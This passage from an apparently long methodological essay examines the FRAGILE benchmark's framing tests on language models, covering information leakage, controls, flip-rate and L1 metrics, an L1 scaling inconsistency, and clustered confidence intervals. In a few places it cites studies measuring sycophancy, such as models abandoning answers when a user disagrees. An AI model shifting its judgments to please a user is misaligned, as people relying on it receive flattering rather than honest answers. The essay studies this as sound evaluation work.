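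Kirch and colleagues described the categories to the models in three ways:

| Category | Neutral wording (the patient's condition) | Action wording (what the team does) | Outcome wording (what the patient gets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injuries, unlikely to worsen for days | Send the patient elsewhere | No treatment from this team for a long time |
| Delayed | Serious injuries, unlikely to worsen much for several hours | Wait until the severely injured have had help | No treatment for several hours |
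| Immediate | Needs care within an hour to survive | Help, or get the resources to help | Treatment within the next hour |
| Expectant or deceased | Unlikely to survive | Palliative care and pain relief | Palliative care and pain relief only |

The outcome wording for "immediate" and "delayed" differs only in time, so a rewrite that changes the time turns one category into the other.

The way FRAGILE assigns frames makes this worse. Suppose a model correctly picks "immediate" over "delayed" for the man with the neck wound. FRAGILE then gives "immediate" the long-term wording and "delayed" the short-term wording. If the rewritten options offer him treatment "over time" or treatment "right now", a model with sound clinical judgment will pick the second, because he will die without prompt care. The benchmark counts this as a flip, even though the model made the same clinical judgment both times.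 This may be a large part of the reason timing words produce more flips in triage than in any other domain in the benchmark.

Kirch and colleagues' wordings aren't equivalent either. The neutral wording describes how to recognise an immediate patient, while the action wording describes only what to do with one. Models did best with the neutral wording, and Kirch and colleagues recommend factual prompts for medical decisions, but the models may simply have done better because that wording included the definitions. The differences were also small. In the paper's statistical models, the typical variation between wordings was at most about seven percentage points of accuracy, although three wordings are too few to estimate it well. The variation between patients was many times larger.

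One advantage of triage for a framing test is that each patient has a correct category, so a researcher can see both whether rewording an option changed the model's answer and whether it made the answer wrong.

### What a choice of words gives away

A rewording can give a reader new information that it doesn't state. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence that psychologists had treated as one. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if a listener can't learn anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

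A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is an eighth full. These descriptions are logically equivalent, but which one a speaker chooses depends partly on what they know and think about the cup.

In a later book chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie state when the choice of wording gives a listener relevant information. Let C be a background fact relevant to the choice, and let "A" and "B" be the two wordings. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, so that P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then Bayes' theorem gives P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"), so a listener who hears "A" should be more confident of C than one who hears "B".

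People give a research team more money when they read that 60% of its projects succeed than when they read that 40% fail. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* suggests that this is because speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that is impressive in general. As an invented example, suppose that half of all teams are impressive, and that managers quote the success rate for 80% of the impressive teams and 40% of the others, and otherwise quote the failure rate. A listener who hears the success rate should then think there is a 67% chance that the team is impressive, while one who hears the failure rate should think there is a 25% chance. The second listener has a good reason to offer less money, even though both know what share of the projects succeeded.

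Sher and McKenzie argue that logically equivalent statements can justify different choices, even though anything that follows from one follows from the other. An experimenter can't place a bare fact in somebody's head. The participant knows that a speaker *said* "60% succeed", which isn't equivalent to the speaker having said "40% fail". They conclude that the traditional principle of description invariance is wrong as it stands, because rationality requires the same choice only when descriptions are information-equivalent, and logical equivalence alone isn't enough.

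Their best evidence concerns descriptions of a single proportion, such as a survival rate or the fat content of beef. They say it is an open question whether leakage explains choices between a sure option and a gamble, so the disease problem may still be a true violation of invariance.

More recent experiments on people support the leakage account. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave participants a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls "do just as well as" boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and the other swapped the two. Participants then said which gender was naturally better at maths. Later in the first experiment, the 597 participants took a separate test of whether they could infer a speaker's beliefs from sentences of this form. Those who had named the gender used as the standard scored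 80%, and those who had named the other gender scored 70% (guessing would give 50%). People who were better at inferring a speaker's beliefs were therefore more likely to show the framing effect. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, including for groups with no reputation at maths.

The difference is modest, and readers can notice a hint without accepting it. Participants who said the sentence influenced their answer showed a weaker framing effect than the others, apparently because some of them recognised a stereotype and discounted it. Still, it is hard to call readers irrational for understanding more of what a sentence implies.

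Language models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, so they have probably picked up many of these regularities. This matters for FRAGILE's timing test because someone who writes that the flats will be ready "in the coming days" and the market hall "over time" normally means that the flats will be ready first. Even if each phrase is compatible with the same building schedule, the contrast implies that the schedules differ, so a model that chooses the flats may be reading the text correctly.

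In the experiment, a fixed rule assigned the time phrases, so they carry no information about the repairs, but the prompt doesn't indicate this. A researcher could add a sentence to both versions, such as "A computer added the time phrases without knowing anything about the repairs." If the model treats this sentence as true, P("A" | C) and P("A" | not C) are equal, so the phrase gives no evidence about C. Any flips that remained would be much better evidence of a framing effect. This control wouldn't help where the wording states a new fact outright, as in the censorship example, and the odd sentence might itself affect the model's choices.

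### When two outcomes count as the same

There is also a risk of treating every rewording as a change in outcome, in which case no framing test could find an inconsistency. For example, someone could argue that a vividly described rescue is a different outcome from the same rescue described plainly, so a model that prefers the vivid one hasn't contradicted itself.

Philosophers of decision theory treat this as a problem of how finely to divide outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular, which looks irrational. Maurice replies that staying home makes him look like a coward when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have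 gone to Rome. Once he counts these as two different outcomes, he can rank all four options consistently, from best to worst: staying home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying home instead of mountaineering.

Broome worries that if people may divide outcomes however they like, they can make any set of preferences consistent, so the requirement to be consistent rules nothing out. He suggests two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing about them justifies a preference.

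Either remedy gives the same answers for FRAGILE. Returning 40 families to their homes within days is a different outcome from returning them within years, and it is rational to prefer it, so a model may treat the two options differently. But there is no good reason to prefer a repair because its description contains the word "hammer", so a model that changes its choice because of that word has made a mistake.

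Mamou thinks that Broome asks too much of decision theory. In his view, the theory starts from a given description of the options, assumes that it includes everything the chooser cares about, and provides no way to judge whether the description is a good one. This view belongs to a tradition going back to David Hume, which holds that no preference is irrational on its own, only in combination with others. A model that cared about vivid imagery for its own sake would then be eccentric but not irrational.

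This dispute matters less for a practical test than it might seem. A hospital doesn't need a theory of rationality to decide that a patient's place in the queue should not depend on how vividly someone wrote the notes. The relevant standard is what the people relying on the model would care about if they knew the facts.

One way to decide whether housing "in the coming days" and housing "over time" are different outcomes is to ask the model whether it prefers the first to the second, and treat them as different if it does. James Dreier proposed something similar for Maurice, who would have to compare options that he could never face side by side. Mamou objects that such comparisons, though sometimes evidence of what a person cares about, don't settle whether the original preferences were reasonable. A model's answer to the direct question may also depend on the wording.

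### A check for paired texts

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about each pair before any model sees it.

1. Does each text follow from the other, given what the scenario says?
2. Would a well-informed person, choosing on behalf of those affected, value the two described options differently?
3. Does the choice of wording hint at facts that neither text states?

Here is how some of the pairs discussed so far would do:

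| Rewording | Each follows from the other? | Valued differently? | Hints at new facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "200 saved" to "400 die" | Yes, if 600 are at risk | No | Unsettled |
| "75% lean" to "25% fat" | Yes | No | Yes, about how fatty beef usually is |
| "restoring housing" to "restoring housing in the coming days" | No, the original gives no date | Yes | Yes, that the other repair is slower |
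| "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" | No, the original doesn't promise success | Yes | Yes, that the post was likely to spread |
| "immediate needs" to "enduring needs" | No, in either direction | Yes | Yes, that the emergency is over |
| "You must stop" to "You halt right there" | No, in either direction | Yes | Yes, that stopping was possible |

A pair that fails either of the first two questions doesn't belong in a test of framing. It may still be worth running as a test of how models respond to information about timing or success, if the researcher reports it separately. A pair that fails only the third question can stay if the experiment includes a control for leakage, such as the sentence about the computer.

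The first question is the easiest to apply at scale. A judge, human or model, could read the two texts and list everything a reader would learn from only one of them, including dates. That list would rarely be empty for FRAGILE's timing texts. Answering the second question requires people who know the subject, particularly in triage, where a layperson may not realise that "delayed" is partly a judgement about the patient's condition.

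### Timing pairs that keep the facts fixed

FRAGILE's idea of stressing near or distant effects could pass this check if every version of the scenario gave the timetable. The flood scenario might specify that either repair would take six weeks and that either building would then last 30 years. One version of the flats option could then offer the families homes "within weeks" and another, homes "for decades to come". Both follow from the scenario, so the rewording changes only the emphasis. The scenario would also have to give a timetable for the lost trust, including how soon people would be angry and for how long.

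A different design keeps the time the same and changes how the text expresses it. In 2005, Read and colleagues compared people's choices when a time was given as a calendar date and as the equivalent delay. If today is 1 March 2027, a payment of $120 "on 1 March 2028" and a payment of $120 "in one year" are the same payment. It is worth about $109 today to a chooser with a 10% discount rate, who should therefore turn down $100 now under either wording. Both versions of the prompt have to state today's date, because a language model may otherwise be unable to work out the delay. The flood decision is easy to adapt, with housing restored "on 1 June" in one version and "in three months" in the other.

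Hidden-zero wording, which Magen and colleagues introduced in 2008, states the $0 payments that each option usually leaves out. The ordinary version offers $100 today or $120 in a year. The reworded version offers "$100 today and $0 in a year" or "$0 today and $120 in a year". Most readers would assume the zeros anyway, so the facts stay the same, and the two reworded options have the same number of words.

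*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint, reports that language models show the hidden-zero effect (more patience when the options state their zero payoffs), the magnitude effect (more patience when the sums are larger) and a sign effect, which concerns the difference between gains and losses. The preprint calls all three framing manipulations, but only the hidden-zero effect is a framing effect in the strict sense, because only there does the model face the same choice described in two ways. The other two manipulations change the consequences, either by changing the amount of money or by replacing a gain with a loss.

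## Running the test and scoring the changes

A model's choice can flip even when the paired texts match perfectly, because its answer also depends on chance and on details such as which option comes first. Controls measure how many flips these other causes produce, and any flips beyond that number may be due to the framing.

For each majority vote, Hwang and colleagues tell the model to output only a single answer, draw ten answers at temperature 0.7, and discard any that are neither A nor B. The flip rate is the share of decisions on which the majority votes for the base and framed versions differ.

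### Comparing a text with itself

Suppose a model picks option A on 60% of draws, whatever the wording, and the researcher takes the majority choice from ten draws. The model picks A at least six times with probability 0.633 and exactly five times with probability 0.201. If the researcher breaks ties at random, A wins the vote with probability 0.633 + 0.201/2, or about 0.733. Two independent votes on the same text then disagree with probability 2 × 0.733 × 0.267, or about 0.39, so the researcher would measure a flip rate of about 39% without any change in wording.

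| Chance of A on each draw | Chance that a ten-draw vote goes to A | Chance that two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 39% |
| 70% | 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 98% | 4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Chance flips therefore come almost entirely from close decisions. If 30% of a benchmark's decisions were at 60% and the rest at 90%, the flip rate on identical texts would be about 12%. More draws help, but slowly. With 101 draws per version, two votes would disagree about 4% of the time at 60%, but still about 45% of the time at 52%. (The tenth draw adds nothing, incidentally. A ten-draw vote with random tie-breaking is exactly as reliable as a nine-draw vote.)

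The obvious control is to run the base version twice. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, which studied how short added cues change models' answers to questions such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. When they repeated the unmodified questions, the share of answers favouring a given group moved by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The cues moved it by 12 to 18 points. A flip rate would probably have been noisier, because it counts every chance flip, while flips in opposite directions cancel out in an overall share.

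A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can compare them directly instead of sampling one-word answers. This removes the random variation that comes from sampling, but a model that gives one option a 51% probability can still switch to favoring the other after a trivial change to the text.

Real influences also have more effect on close decisions. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a suggestion changes a model's answer only if its push is at least as large as the model's initial lead for that answer, so the paper compares suggestions only among questions with similar leads. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found the same pattern in how often models give way to a user who disagrees. A mildly worded contrary opinion moved Anthropic's Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points over all 240 moral questions, but by 91.7 points on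 the ten where its earlier answers had been divided.

The same model will therefore flip more often on a benchmark with more close decisions, and a low flip rate may only mean that one option was far ahead in most decisions before the rewording. It helps to report the flip rate separately for close and lopsided decisions.

### Label swaps

A label swap repeats a decision with the two options in reverse order. It detects whether a model tends to choose a particular position or letter regardless of what the option says. For example, a model that always answers A never changes its answer when an option is reworded, so it would appear perfectly stable in a framing test without a label swap.

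FRAGILE includes both orders of every decision, but a model that always answers A still has a flip rate of zero if the researcher scores each order only against its own base version. To detect this, the researcher also has to compare the two base versions and check whether the model picks the same option in both.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows why this comparison needs two numbers, one for how often the chosen option changes with the order and one for how unevenly those changing answers are split between the letters. Suppose two models see every decision in both orders, and each answers A 60% of the time. The first might answer A both times on 20% of decisions and follow the content on the rest. The second might answer A both times on 30% of decisions, B both times on another 10%, and follow the content on the rest. Position then determines the choice on 20% of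 decisions for the first model and 40% for the second.

Averaging an option's probability over both orders cancels a steady preference for one position. If a model picks the flats with probability 0.8 when they come first and 0.5 when they come second, the average is 0.65. The researcher can then compare this with the average for the framed version.

### Paraphrases and filler text

A paraphrase baseline measures how often the model flips when the text is reworded without any intended framing. Hwang and colleagues made their paraphrases by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. Their three main models had average flip rates of 11% to 23% on these paraphrases. A framing flip rate of 20% could therefore come from rewording alone, so a more useful figure is the framing flip rate minus the paraphrase flip rate on the same decisions.

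The baseline paraphrase has to change about as much text as the framing does. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses single-word swaps such as "said" for "stated", and argues that nobody can interpret a flip rate of 10% without such a baseline. One-word swaps suit a test that changes one word at a time, but they would probably understate the noise in FRAGILE, which rewrites whole options. Some of the paper's other swaps, such as "two" for "three", also change facts, so they work as a baseline only where those facts are irrelevant to the answer.

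A paraphrase can also serve as a baseline for judging a large effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examined whether models' preferences depend on the setting they are deployed in. Changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while changing the wording did so in 10%.

Neutral filler of the same length as the framed text controls for added length, which paraphrases usually can't do because they stay close to the original length. Huang and Zhang inserted short texts into conversations as though they were the model's own earlier answers. Models were 3.1 points less likely to abandon an earlier answer under pressure when it included reasons than when it gave only a verdict. But filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought without giving any argument, produced much of the same effect. Without the filler, a reader would have attributed the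 effect to the reasons, when it came mostly from length and form.

Blandfort and colleagues made neutral versions of their cues by keeping the grammar and removing the relevance. They replaced a statement that survey respondents preferred to save one group with a statement that the group listens to more jazz. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the jazz statement had a larger effect than the survey statement (about 2.9 in log-odds, against 1.6), apparently because the model was reacting largely to the mention of the group. A vividness test has a similar problem, because the vivid option also stands out as the only one that was reworded. The neutral version should therefore reword the same option in plain language at the same length.

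### A change that should matter

A positive control checks that a model reacts to a relevant fact, whereas the controls so far check that it ignores things it should ignore. In the flood decision, a researcher could reduce the number of families from 40 to four and keep the number of shopkeepers at 40. A model that was choosing the flats for the families' sake should then choose the flats less often.

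A model can look stable because its answers don't depend on the question. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested whether 21 models gave consistent probabilities to related questions, for example whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to one. A reference program that ignored the input and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4 out of 100, higher than the best of the 21 models, which scored 83.9.

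Suppose two models each flip on 5% of framed decisions. When the number of families falls to four, the first flips on 70% of decisions and the second on 6%. Only the first should get credit for ignoring the framing, because the second rarely changes its choice even when the number of families changes.

A researcher can also use a graded positive control to express the size of a framing effect in meaningful units. They could run the decision with 40, 45 and 50 families and see how much each increase raises the share of answers that choose the flats. If vivid wording has the same effect as adding five families, a hospital or council can judge whether that is tolerable more easily than if it were given only a flip rate.

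### Giving the frame to each option in turn

FRAGILE always frames the options against the model's first choice, so its results can't show whether a model switches because of the framing or because its choices are generally unstable. For example, two hypothetical models both choose the flats 90% of the time in the base version. The table shows how often each model chooses the flats after the options are reworded.

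| Model | Base version | Near wording on the market hall | Near wording on the flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracted to nearness | 90% | 45% | 97% |
| Unsettled by any rewording | 90% | 45% | 45% |

FRAGILE runs only the middle condition, in which both models switch their choices and so look identical. The last column shows how they differ. The first model shifts towards whichever option is worded as nearer. The second responds the same way to both rewordings, so nearness itself makes no difference to its choices.

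Real models differ in this way. Blandfort and colleagues ran each cue in both directions, regardless of the model's first answer. In one condition, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose a given age group 47% of the time. A sentence saying that a thoughtful assistant would favour one side or the other moved this to 2% or 95%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning saved the old 42% of the time in another condition. When the user preferred saving the young, the figure fell to 11%, but when the user preferred saving the old it also fell, to 26%. A study that ran only the first cue would have concluded that GPT-5.2 does what the user wants. (These cues openly favour a group, so they test persuasion more than framing, but the design carries over.)

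A full crossing also varies the order of the options. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b pairs of documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Each pair appeared in four versions, varying the order of the documents and which word was labeled as a recent update. If only the order had been swapped, a general preference for the word "Waterfall" would still have looked like trust in the document that recommended it.

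The same arithmetic works for the flood decision. Suppose a model chooses the flats at these rates:

| Near wording on | Flats listed first | Flats listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Flats | 70% | 60% |
| Market hall | 50% | 40% |

The model picks the flats 55% of the time on average, so it slightly prefers them. It picks them 65% of the time when they have the near wording and 45% when the market hall does, a framing gap of 20 points. It picks them 60% of the time when they come first and 50% when they come second, a position gap of 10 points. Fitch does these calculations in log-odds and reports half of each gap as the effect. In Fitch's test, which used one model and 13 pairs of words, the labels had about four times as much influence as the order.

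Choosing the frames by the model's first answer also creates a statistical bias. In the earlier example, the model picks A on 60% of draws. Over many rounds of ten draws, the winning option has an average share of about 65%, because an option sometimes wins by luck. In a second round on identical text, the same option's average share is only about 55%. If the researcher uses the first ten answers both to assign the frames and to measure the base preference, this ten-point drop looks like an effect of the frame.

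Huang and Zhang saw a version of this when they put a model's own less usual answer into a conversation. Nine of ten models tended to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said next. The remedy takes only one extra round of base answers. The first round can determine which option gets which frame, and a fresh second round can provide the comparison. Subtracting a paraphrase baseline also removes most of the bias, if the paraphrases are scored against the same base answers.

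### Flip rate, directional shift and L1 distance

The net directional shift measures how far the model moved towards the option that the frame was meant to favour, whereas the flip rate only measures how often its choice changed. For each decision, the researcher subtracts that option's probability in the base version from its probability in the framed version, then averages the differences across decisions. A shift in the opposite direction counts as negative, so random changes tend to cancel out.

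L1 distance measures the size of the change but ignores its direction. For two options, it is

L1 = |p_framed(A) − p_base(A)| + |p_framed(B) − p_base(B)|.

Because the two probabilities add up to one, they change by the same absolute amount, so L1 is twice the absolute change in either. It ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

Hwang and colleagues combine the flip with L1 to put every decision into one of four categories, with a threshold of 0.3 between low and high. Here is an example with four flood-like decisions, in each of which the model first chose the market hall and the frame favours the flats:

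| Market hall in base version | Market hall in framed version | Shift towards flats | L1 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | +30 points | 0.60 | Flip, high L1 |
| 55% | 45% | +10 points | 0.20 | Flip, low L1 |
| 95% | 60% | +35 points | 0.70 | No flip, high L1 |
| 80% | 85% | −5 points | 0.10 | No flip, low L1 |

The flip rate is 50%, the net directional shift is 17.5 points towards the flats, and the mean L1 is 0.40. The third decision changes the most but does not count as a flip.

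A large shift in a model's probabilities may not change its choice. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measured how models allocate medical treatment when they learn more about the patients. Learning that a patient was a caregiver moved DeepSeek V4 Flash's probabilities further than any other combination of model and attribute in the study, but its choice flipped in only 19% of cases because that patient often started too far behind. The paper uses the average shift in probability as its main score, partly because it is more stable than the flip rate with 20 samples per question.

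The flip rate is still useful because each flip changes a decision, such as whether a patient gets a treatment. But readers also need the directional shift to know whether the frame moved the model's choices toward one option or changed them in no consistent direction.

### The factor of one half

Hwang and colleagues define L1 in two ways. In the main text, they use the formula above. In an appendix, they first halve the sum, which gives total variation distance and runs from 0 to 1, but a few paragraphs later they give the formula without the half.

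To justify the threshold of 0.3, the appendix gives the example of a model moving from 65/35 to 35/65. Halving the sum of the absolute changes gives a score of (0.30 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30, which matches the appendix. Without halving, the score is 0.60, as in the first row of the table above.

The reported results are possible only if L1 is calculated without the factor of one half. With that factor, L1 could be at most 1, but one of the smaller models has a mean L1 of 1.169 on triage decisions with timing frames. Two of the three main models also have standard deviations above 0.7 for value-tinted narration, and values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. A "high" L1 therefore means a shift of at least 15 percentage points, such as from 65/35 to 50/50, half as large as the paper's explanation suggests.

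The same confusion may explain another discrepancy. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with timing frames, 20.0% of decisions are flips with high L1 in the comparison with paraphrases, but only 10.5% are in the comparison of mitigation methods, although the overall flip rate is 30.2% in both. The share of decisions with high L1 and no flip also falls, from 16.2% to 3.9%. Both shares would fall this way if Llama's L1 scores included the factor of one half in only one comparison, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

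The results also depend on where the probabilities come from. The paper describes estimating them from the ten sampled answers, but elsewhere it describes L1 as a distance between "confidence distributions", and its confidence scores come from the model's own probabilities. A model that picks A 60% of the time would show a flip with high L1 in about 30% of comparisons between identical texts if the probabilities are estimated from sampled answers, but almost never if they are the model's own.

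Llama's paraphrase results suggest that its choice probabilities were computed rather than estimated from ten sampled answers. In the timing baseline, about 21% of its decisions flipped with low L1. Ten sampled answers could produce at most about 13%, even if Llama were evenly split on every decision, because a flip with so small a change requires a tied vote. If this is right, the flips with low L1 are mostly due to chance on close decisions, and the flips with high L1 are better evidence of an effect.

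### How uncertain the scores are

A flip rate is an estimate from a sample of decisions, so it needs a confidence interval. The interval for a comparison should use the fact that both conditions cover the same decisions. Suppose that, out of 400 decisions, 50 flip under both the framing and the paraphrase, 70 flip only under the framing, and 30 flip only under the paraphrase. The flip rates are 30% and 20%. If b and c are the two counts of decisions that flip under only one condition, and n is the total, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

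√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a difference of 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 5.2 to 14.8. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would widen the interval to about 4 to 16.

That calculation still assumes that the 400 decisions are independent. If they are 200 decisions, each presented in two orders, the second order adds less information than a new decision would. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction called the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With m = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1.6. The interval widens by a factor of √1.6, to about 3.9 to 16.1.

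Larger clusters reduce the effective sample size more. FRAGILE's timing results for triage appear to cover 400 items, since every reported rate is a multiple of a quarter of a percentage point, allowing for rounding. But these items draw on only 87 patients, so many must share a patient. If this had the same effect as clusters of five items with ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 400 items would be about as informative as 133 independent ones. The margin of error on a flip rate of 55% would then be about 8 points, rather than the 5 points calculated by treating the items as independent. The value-tinted results for triage are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of only 100 items, and their margin of error would be about 10 points even without clustering.

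With a cluster bootstrap, the researcher doesn't have to guess ρ. The researcher draws whole base decisions at random with replacement, keeping each one's orders, frames, paraphrases and sampled answers, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. If several decisions share a patient or a court case, the researcher should draw patients or cases instead. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared models' research proposals, this method widened the intervals by 11% to 27% without changing the models' ranking.

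A cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 84 answers for each of 20 items. The p-value for one result rose from 0.025 to 0.18 under the bootstrap, although the effect kept the same sign in 99.5% of the repetitions. The paper attributes the rise to a few unstable repetitions and keeps the original test, but 20 items are too few to settle the matter.

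The wording of a frame is also a sample, and many tests use only one wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested whether confident assertions sway models' answers about African-language content, and found an effect of 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points depending on which of three prompt wordings it used. Resampling the wordings along with the questions gave an average of 30.4 points and an interval from 20.7 to 42.0, which is still too narrow because there were only three wordings. Other effects vary less with wording. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) used three wordings of each frame, checked that the new ones didn't add any reward or penalty, and got similar results from all three. Researchers can't know in advance how much a frame's effect will depend on its wording, so testing several wordings of each framed text is more useful than collecting another thousand decisions with one.

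Statistical significance means little if the comparison is with zero. Hwang and colleagues test whether the L1 distance is greater than zero and get p < 0.001 for every model and every kind of framing. But L1 distance can't be negative, so any change makes it positive, and their own paraphrases produce average distances between 0.05 and 0.20. It is more informative to test whether the framing moves the model further than the paraphrase does on the same decisions.

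A claim that framing has no effect needs its own test, because a confidence interval that includes zero may also include large effects. The usual method is to decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, say three points either way, and check whether the whole 90% interval lies inside that range. Fitch tested the effect of document order this way and couldn't show that it was negligible in any of ten conditions.

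### A checklist for reported results

- How often does the model flip when it reads the identical text again, and when it reads a paraphrase that changes about as much text?
- Did the researchers compare the two orders of the options with each other, or only include both?
- Is the framed option longer than the other, and did a neutral text of the same length have the same effect?
- Does the model change its choice when a relevant fact changes?
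- Did each option receive each frame, regardless of the model's first answer?
- Does the report give a directional shift as well as a flip rate, and separate close decisions from lopsided ones?
- If it uses L1, does the scale end at 1 or 2, and do the probabilities come from sampled answers or from the model itself?
- Do the confidence intervals treat related items as clusters, and how many wordings of each frame do they cover?

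## What happens when the timing words change

FRAGILE's timing test gives short-term wording to the option a model first rejected and long-term wording to the option it chose. Hwang and colleagues ran the test mainly on three small open models from 2024: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Llama changed its choice in 30.2% of decisions, compared with 23.3% when the options were paraphrased without timing words. The rates were 23.0% and 15.9% for Mistral, and 37.9% and 19.8% for Qwen.

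The timing words therefore seem to add about 7 points to the flip rate for Llama and Mistral and 18 points for Qwen. But the results differ greatly between domains. Each cell below gives the flip rate with timing words, then the rate with paraphrases. The last row is a simple average of the three domains other than triage.

| Domain | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | 78.8% / 42.2% | 56.0% / 12.5% | 55.2% / 23.5% |
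| Supreme Court cases | 23.6% / 21.0% | 23.1% / 18.2% | 27.2% / 19.8% |
| Role conflicts | 23.0% / 22.2% | 14.5% / 22.2% | 53.2% / 29.0% |
| Moral dilemmas | 11.5% / 15.5% | 9.9% / 13.2% | 26.1% / 13.3% |
| Reported average | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Average without triage | 19.4% / 19.6% | 15.8% / 17.9% | 35.5% / 20.7% |

### The averages without triage

Outside triage, only Qwen still flips much more often after a change of timing words than after a paraphrase. Llama flips about equally often after either, and Mistral flips slightly less often after a change of timing words.

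Triage affects the reported averages so much because the test oversamples it. Triage makes up less than 2% of the benchmark, but the averages are consistent with a sample in which about a fifth of the items are triage. If each domain were weighted by its share of the benchmark, Llama would flip on about 24% of decisions with timing words and 22% with paraphrases. The figures would be 17% and 20% for Mistral, and 45% and 26% for Qwen.

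Which average to use depends on the claim. The reported average supports the claim that timing words change these models' choices more than paraphrases do, for a mixture of decisions that includes a lot of triage. It doesn't support the broader claim that the effect extends to legal, moral and personal decisions. The evidence for that comes almost entirely from one model.

The Supreme Court cases are a possible exception, because the timing words produce more flips there in all three models. But the gaps are only 2.6, 4.9 and 7.4 points. With about 400 decisions per domain, a gap under about six points could easily be sampling error, and only Qwen's 7.4-point gap is larger than that.

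Mistral's result on role conflicts is stranger, because it flips on fewer of these decisions with timing words (14.5%) than with paraphrases (22.2%). The difference is too large to dismiss as chance. The back-translated paraphrases may have changed the meaning more than the timing words did, or the long-term wording may have made Mistral's first choice more attractive and so kept it from flipping. A reversed run would test the second explanation.

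### Flips with a large shift in probability

Nearly tied decisions already flip about half the time, so wording with a stronger effect may change the probabilities a lot without causing many more flips. It should still cause more flips with a large shift in probabilities (an L1 distance of at least 0.3), and Hwang and colleagues report that timing words consistently produce more of these than paraphrases do.

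This is true of each model's average but not of every domain. In four of the twelve comparisons, the paraphrases produced at least as many large-shift flips as the timing words did: Mistral on moral dilemmas and role conflicts, and Qwen on moral dilemmas and Supreme Court cases.

Averaging the three domains other than triage gives these rates:

| Model | Large-shift flips, timing / paraphrase | Small-shift flips, timing / paraphrase |
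|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% / 2.9% | 9.9% / 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.9% / 12.2% | 2.0% / 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7% / 15.9% | 17.8% / 4.8% |

Llama now shows the clearest effect. Its total number of flips hardly changes, but its large-shift flips more than triple. This would happen if many of Llama's decisions were close to begin with and the timing words pushed them firmly to one side.

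Llama's large-shift figures may mix halved and unhalved L1 distances, which would explain why its overall timing rate is 20.0% in one comparison and 10.5% in another. If the paper halved the paraphrase scores but not the timing scores in the table, a paraphrase had to produce twice the shift to count as large. The 10.5% rate is still about eight points above the paraphrase average of 2.7%, but triage could account for the whole gap. If triage is a fifth of the sample and half of its items are large-shift flips, triage alone adds ten points to the overall rate.

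Qwen has the opposite pattern. Nearly all its extra flips outside triage are small-shift flips, so the timing words mostly changed decisions that were already close. A weak but steady preference for the option that sounds nearer would produce this result. Qwen may also have written the reworded options itself, and a model may react differently to its own phrasing. In either case, the flips reflect how often Qwen is undecided more than how strongly time words move it.

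### What the triage flips mean

In triage, the models are certainly reacting to the wording, because the effect is too large for any of these problems to explain. Large-shift flips rise from 2.0% to 63.7% for Llama, from 10.8% to 55.8% for Mistral and from 21.8% to 44.8% for Qwen. Whether this is a framing effect is much less certain, because "immediate" and "delayed" are medical categories and a time phrase can change which treatment an option describes.

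The flips are easier to interpret alongside the models' accuracy. Hwang and colleagues' figures for a correction method imply that, with the timing words and no correction, Llama answered 49.8% of triage items correctly, Mistral 45.8% and Qwen 50.0%. Random guessing between the two options would average 50%.

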